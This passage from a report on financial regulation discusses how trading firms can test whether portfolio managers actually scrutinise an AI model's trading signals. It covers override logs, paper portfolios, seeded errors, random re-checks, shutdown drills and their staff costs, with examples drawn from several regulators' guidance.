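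The suggestions for generative AI in FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 include logging prompts and responses, recording which model version was used, and having people review the output. A broker that did the same for a trading model would have much of what it needs to test oversight by studying its traders' decisions.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission is stricter about language models used to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research. Since November 2024, it has expected a person to check the model's output for factual accuracy before a firm uses it for these purposes. This wouldn't cover a model that forecasts XYZ's returns from numerical data for the firm's own traders. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed broader guidelines that include human oversight among the controls financial firms should apply according to the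 risk.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of the world's securities regulators, recommended in 2021 that firms make specific senior managers responsible for AI and keep testing and monitoring their algorithms. The recommendations are addressed to regulators and don't bind firms directly.

### No minimum override rate

ESMA's briefing, the FCA's 2025 review and the AFM's 2026 notice set no minimum override rate and don't require firms to log the signals that traders decline. The American, Hong Kong and Singaporean documents also set no minimum rate.

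Supervisors are right not to set a minimum override rate. Suppose a regulator required traders to override at least 5% of signals. A manager who receives sixty proposals a week would have to refuse or change three. If only one were flawed, the manager would have to override two sound ones as well. Refusing two sound signals every week would cost the fund more than $200,000 a year if a sound signal earns $2,000 on average. The manager could instead meet the quota at almost no cost by cutting two orders from 40,000 shares to 39,900, but bad signals would get through as easily as before.

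A duty to log declined signals would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't set how often traders should disagree with the model and firms already store large amounts of trading data. But by itself, the log would leave out the signals traders followed, including any bad ones they failed to catch.

### The override log

Firms publish little about how they check their own traders, so most of the detailed methods are proposals. Logging overrides is the closest to established practice, because US bank regulators told banks to do it from 2011 until April 2026. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*, an advisory firm's interpretation of what the FCA wants, mentions defined override procedures and evidence that people can challenge AI outputs. *Human judgment vs automation*, a teaching text, proposes recording the reason for each override, the action the model recommended and a later review of the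 decision.

A fuller log would have an entry for every signal. The table shows two invented entries from one Monday morning, after XYZ agreed to a takeover.

| Entry | Refused signal | Followed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Buy 40,000 XYZ; forecast up 2% in a week | Sell 15,000 ABC; forecast down 1.5% in a week |
| Model version | 4.2, data up to Friday 6 p.m. | 4.2, data up to Friday 6 p.m. |
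| Information shown | Forecast, order size, five main features; no news | Forecast, order size, five main features; no news |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted in full |
| Time taken | 4 minutes 15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Reason | Cash takeover at $58 a share, announced Sunday | None requested |
| Approver | Portfolio manager; risk officer confirmed the takeover at 9:20 | Portfolio manager |
| Result after a week | XYZ rose from $57.60 to $57.70; fund missed a $4,000 gain | ABC rose from $30.00 to $30.24; fund missed a $3,600 gain |
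| Later check | Reason was correct | Colleague found no recognisable error |

Neither decision was a mistake, although both lost money and would look wrong in a log that recorded only results. The manager was right to refuse the XYZ trade because the forecast did not account for the takeover. If the fund had made the trade and the deal had collapsed, sending the shares back to $50, it would have lost $304,000. The ABC signal was sound, but the price happened to move the other way.

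A manager who approves a trading signal in six seconds may have read about the company beforehand, so one quick approval doesn't prove carelessness. If the manager approves all the other signals that quickly too, the firm should ask what purpose the approvals serve. Once traders know that their approval times are monitored, however, they can leave a proposal open without reviewing it.

Reasons are also easy to fake. A trader can refuse an order on a hunch, wait for the price to fall and then write that the company's accounts looked suspicious. The firm can prevent this by requiring the reason at the moment of refusal, locking the entry and putting later comments in a separate field. It should also require a reason specific enough for a colleague to check, because busy traders will choose a menu option like "market conditions" for nearly every refusal.

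### Recording the signals that traders follow

A record of every signal, followed or not, is especially useful when the firm discovers a fault later. Suppose it learns in December that a supplier had been sending it wrong figures for small companies since March. The log shows that 40 signals relied on those figures and that the manager refused two of them. The firm learns more about the manager's attention from this than from the yearly override rate, although 40 signals with the same fault are closer to one test than to 40 separate tests. If the firm had logged only overrides, it would see just the two refusals and might conclude that the manager was good at catching bad signals.

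Software can save most of this automatically, including the signal, the model version, what was on the screen and when the manager clicked. Writing reasons takes time, so the firm could ask for them only on overrides and on six approvals chosen at random each week. With two overrides a week and a minute per reason, this would take eight minutes a week. The software should show that an approval has been chosen only after the manager clicks. Otherwise the manager will check those six carefully and approve the rest immediately.

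### Keeping a model-only record

A model-only record shows what the fund would have earned by following every signal. In 1988, André Perold of Harvard Business School proposed a similar comparison, between a real portfolio and a paper one that trades instantly and at no cost, and called the difference implementation shortfall. Trading firms widely use this kind of comparison to measure the cost of carrying out orders, but using it to measure overrides takes more care.

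The firm has to save each signal before a trader sees it and have a paper portfolio follow them all. It also has to calculate the model's later proposals separately for the paper portfolio, because they depend on what a portfolio already holds. Suppose the model proposes buying 40,000 shares of XYZ on Monday, the manager refuses, and the model's target position is the same a week later. The model will propose buying 40,000 again for the real fund, which owns none, but the paper portfolio already owns 40,000 and needs no new trade. If the firm copied the real fund's signals into the paper portfolio, that portfolio would own 160,000 shares after four weeks, and a single disagreement would look like four expensive overrides.

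A firm that left trading costs out of the model-only record would also make its traders' overrides look worse than they were. One of Perold's examples was the research company Value Line, which ranked shares. On paper, its top-ranked shares beat the market by almost 20% a year from 1965 to 1986, but the fund that Value Line ran beat it by only about 2.5%. A firm should also apply its automatic limits to the paper trades, because a trader who refuses a faulty order saves the fund nothing if a hard block would have stopped it anyway.

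The record shows what overrides earn or lose, and it can also reveal overrides that nobody logged. If the real fund holds 10,000 fewer ABC shares than the paper portfolio and the log contains no explanation, somebody probably sold some without recording it. Somebody outside the desk should keep the record, because a trader could still make the comparison look better by switching the model off in a bad week and calling it maintenance, or by choosing a favorable start date.

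A paper portfolio is cheap to store, but keeping every old version of the model and its data is expensive. A desk with few overrides may also need years of data to tell whether their results reflect skill or luck. The record is more useful for finding unexplained differences than for ranking traders.

### Asking for a view before showing the signal

To tell whether a manager agrees with the model or merely defers to it, a firm has to ask for the manager's view before showing the signal, as researchers do in many experiments on AI advice. For trading desks, this is only a proposal.

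The firm could choose six companies at random from the Monday list and show the manager only their names. The manager would have four minutes for each, or 24 minutes in total, to look for news or faulty data that would make a forecast unsafe, and would then record "no problem found" or a specific concern. The software would lock the answer before showing the model's proposal.

Suppose that over ten weeks the manager checks 60 companies, records a concern about five and approves four of those five trades unchanged. The manager may have had good reasons. For example, the model's signal may already have reflected the news. But if the reason in all four cases was the model's apparent confidence, the firm has found deference to the model that it could not have detected from the approvals alone. A manager who never finds a concern may be careless, or there may have been nothing to find. A colleague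 can check which by researching the same companies.

A manager could avoid trouble by answering "no problem found" every time, or by recording a vague concern about every company and later claiming to have foreseen whatever went wrong. Requiring a specific fact, with a link to its source, makes the second trick harder. The manager may also use the previous week's list to guess what the model will propose, so the first view is never completely independent.

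This test doesn't show how the manager treats the other 54 companies. If the firm found that first views often uncovered real problems, it could have the manager always read the weekend's news before opening the list, which might prevent more errors than the test itself.

### Seeding errors

Only seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, because the firm knows which signals are wrong. Airport security has used a similar method for years. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then reveals that the weapon was fictional.

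Trading firms already have some of the equipment they need to test human oversight. The FCA found that most of the firms it reviewed tested their algorithms in their own simulated markets, and that some used past periods of market stress. These tests show how the algorithm behaves, but a firm could use the same simulator to test whether a portfolio manager catches errors. It could replay a past Monday with a misplaced decimal point in one company's accounts and an agreed takeover missing from another's forecast. It could also freeze a price feed so that one share produces no signal, and see whether the manager notices that the share is missing from the list.

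The errors have to be rare for the test to be realistic. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A manager who finds two bad signals in a test of ten will be much more suspicious than on an ordinary trading day.

The test is slow when errors are rare. If one signal in 50 is wrong, the firm would need 1,000 signals to include 20 errors, and one person would take almost 67 hours to review them at four minutes each. The firm could instead plant one false proposal a week on the real list. After 20 weeks, it would have enough planted errors to detect a trader who wasn't looking at the proposals.

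Putting false proposals on a real list is riskier than using a simulator. The software must remove each one after the manager decides and before it can become an order. A separate hard block should stop anything carrying the test label in case that removal fails. The firm should also tell the manager straight away that the proposal was false, so that nobody acts on the false information elsewhere. A firm that isn't confident in these safeguards should stay with the simulator and accept that people will be more alert than usual.

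Traders can game the test by warning one another, or by rejecting every slightly odd signal when they suspect a test is under way, though a high rate of overrides on sound signals would expose the second tactic. The firm should also vary the planted errors, because traders who learn that every test involves a misplaced decimal point will check for that and stop checking signals against the news.

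### Re-checking approved trades

Seeded errors show how traders handle faults that somebody anticipated. To find other faults, a colleague can re-check a random sample of real signals. The FCA found that some firms did something similar in market-abuse surveillance, re-examining a random selection of alerts that staff had already closed. Some also looked for algorithm changes that staff should have classed as material but hadn't.

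For trading signals, the colleague would see only what the manager could have known on Monday morning, not what the price did next. A colleague who knew that ABC's shares later rose would be tempted to find a reason why the manager should have refused to sell. The sample should mix followed and refused signals without marking which is which. The colleague can then find both errors that the manager missed and sound signals that the manager refused.

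A colleague who checks six followed signals a week, at four minutes each, spends 24 minutes a week. After five weeks and 30 signals without finding an error, the firm still couldn't rule out that almost 10% of followed signals contained one. It could check more of the largest orders, where a missed error would be most expensive, as long as it still chose some signals purely at random. Otherwise managers would soon learn that nobody checks small trades.

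Having managers re-check each other's trades can be worthless if they are friendly, because both benefit from finding nothing. The firm can test reviewers the same way it tests traders, by adding a few signals with known errors to the sample they review.

### Practising a shutdown

A manager who notices the same impossible figure in three companies' accounts must refuse those three trades. Somebody must also stop the other 57 proposals and cancel any orders the manager has already approved. A shutdown drill tests whether the desk can do this.

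Drills have a firmer basis in existing rules than the other tests, because RTS 6 requires firms to plan for disruptions and include those plans in their yearly assessment. Dutch supervisors may now see less about the plans in that assessment. In the same April notice, the AFM said that firms no longer have to cover two articles of RTS 6 in the assessment, because DORA, the EU's newer law on digital resilience, covers the same subjects, including business continuity.

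In a useful drill, the manager would see the corrupted accounts in a simulator and have to work out, without being told, that they justified a shutdown. The firm could then record the time from the first sign of trouble to the decision, and from the decision to the last cancelled order. It should also check whether the staff know what the fund already owns and who decides whether to sell it.

A drill is easiest to pass when it is held at a quiet time and everyone has been warned. Surprise drills are more informative but take several people away from their work, perhaps for an hour. Shutting down real trading would be a more complete test, but it could leave the fund with half-finished trades, so most firms should do it rarely and outside busy hours. A desk that performs perfectly in a drill may still approve bad signals that don't look like an emergency.

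### The cost for one desk

The weekly tests would take the manager with sixty proposals 36 minutes. Giving reasons for two overrides and six approvals takes eight minutes, six first views take 24, and one planted error takes four. A colleague would spend another 24 minutes re-checking six approvals. Checking the whole list properly would take four hours. Some of the manager's 36 minutes replaces work that a careful manager would do anyway, such as looking for news about the six companies.

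Building the software would probably cost more than the staff time, especially if it has to plant errors in a real list. A small firm could start by saving every signal and decision, because it can't recover them later. Twice a year, it could also replay an old Monday with a few errors added. If the manager misses a planted hundredfold rise in profit, the firm can add an automatic check for it that week, before it has enough results to calculate a catch rate.
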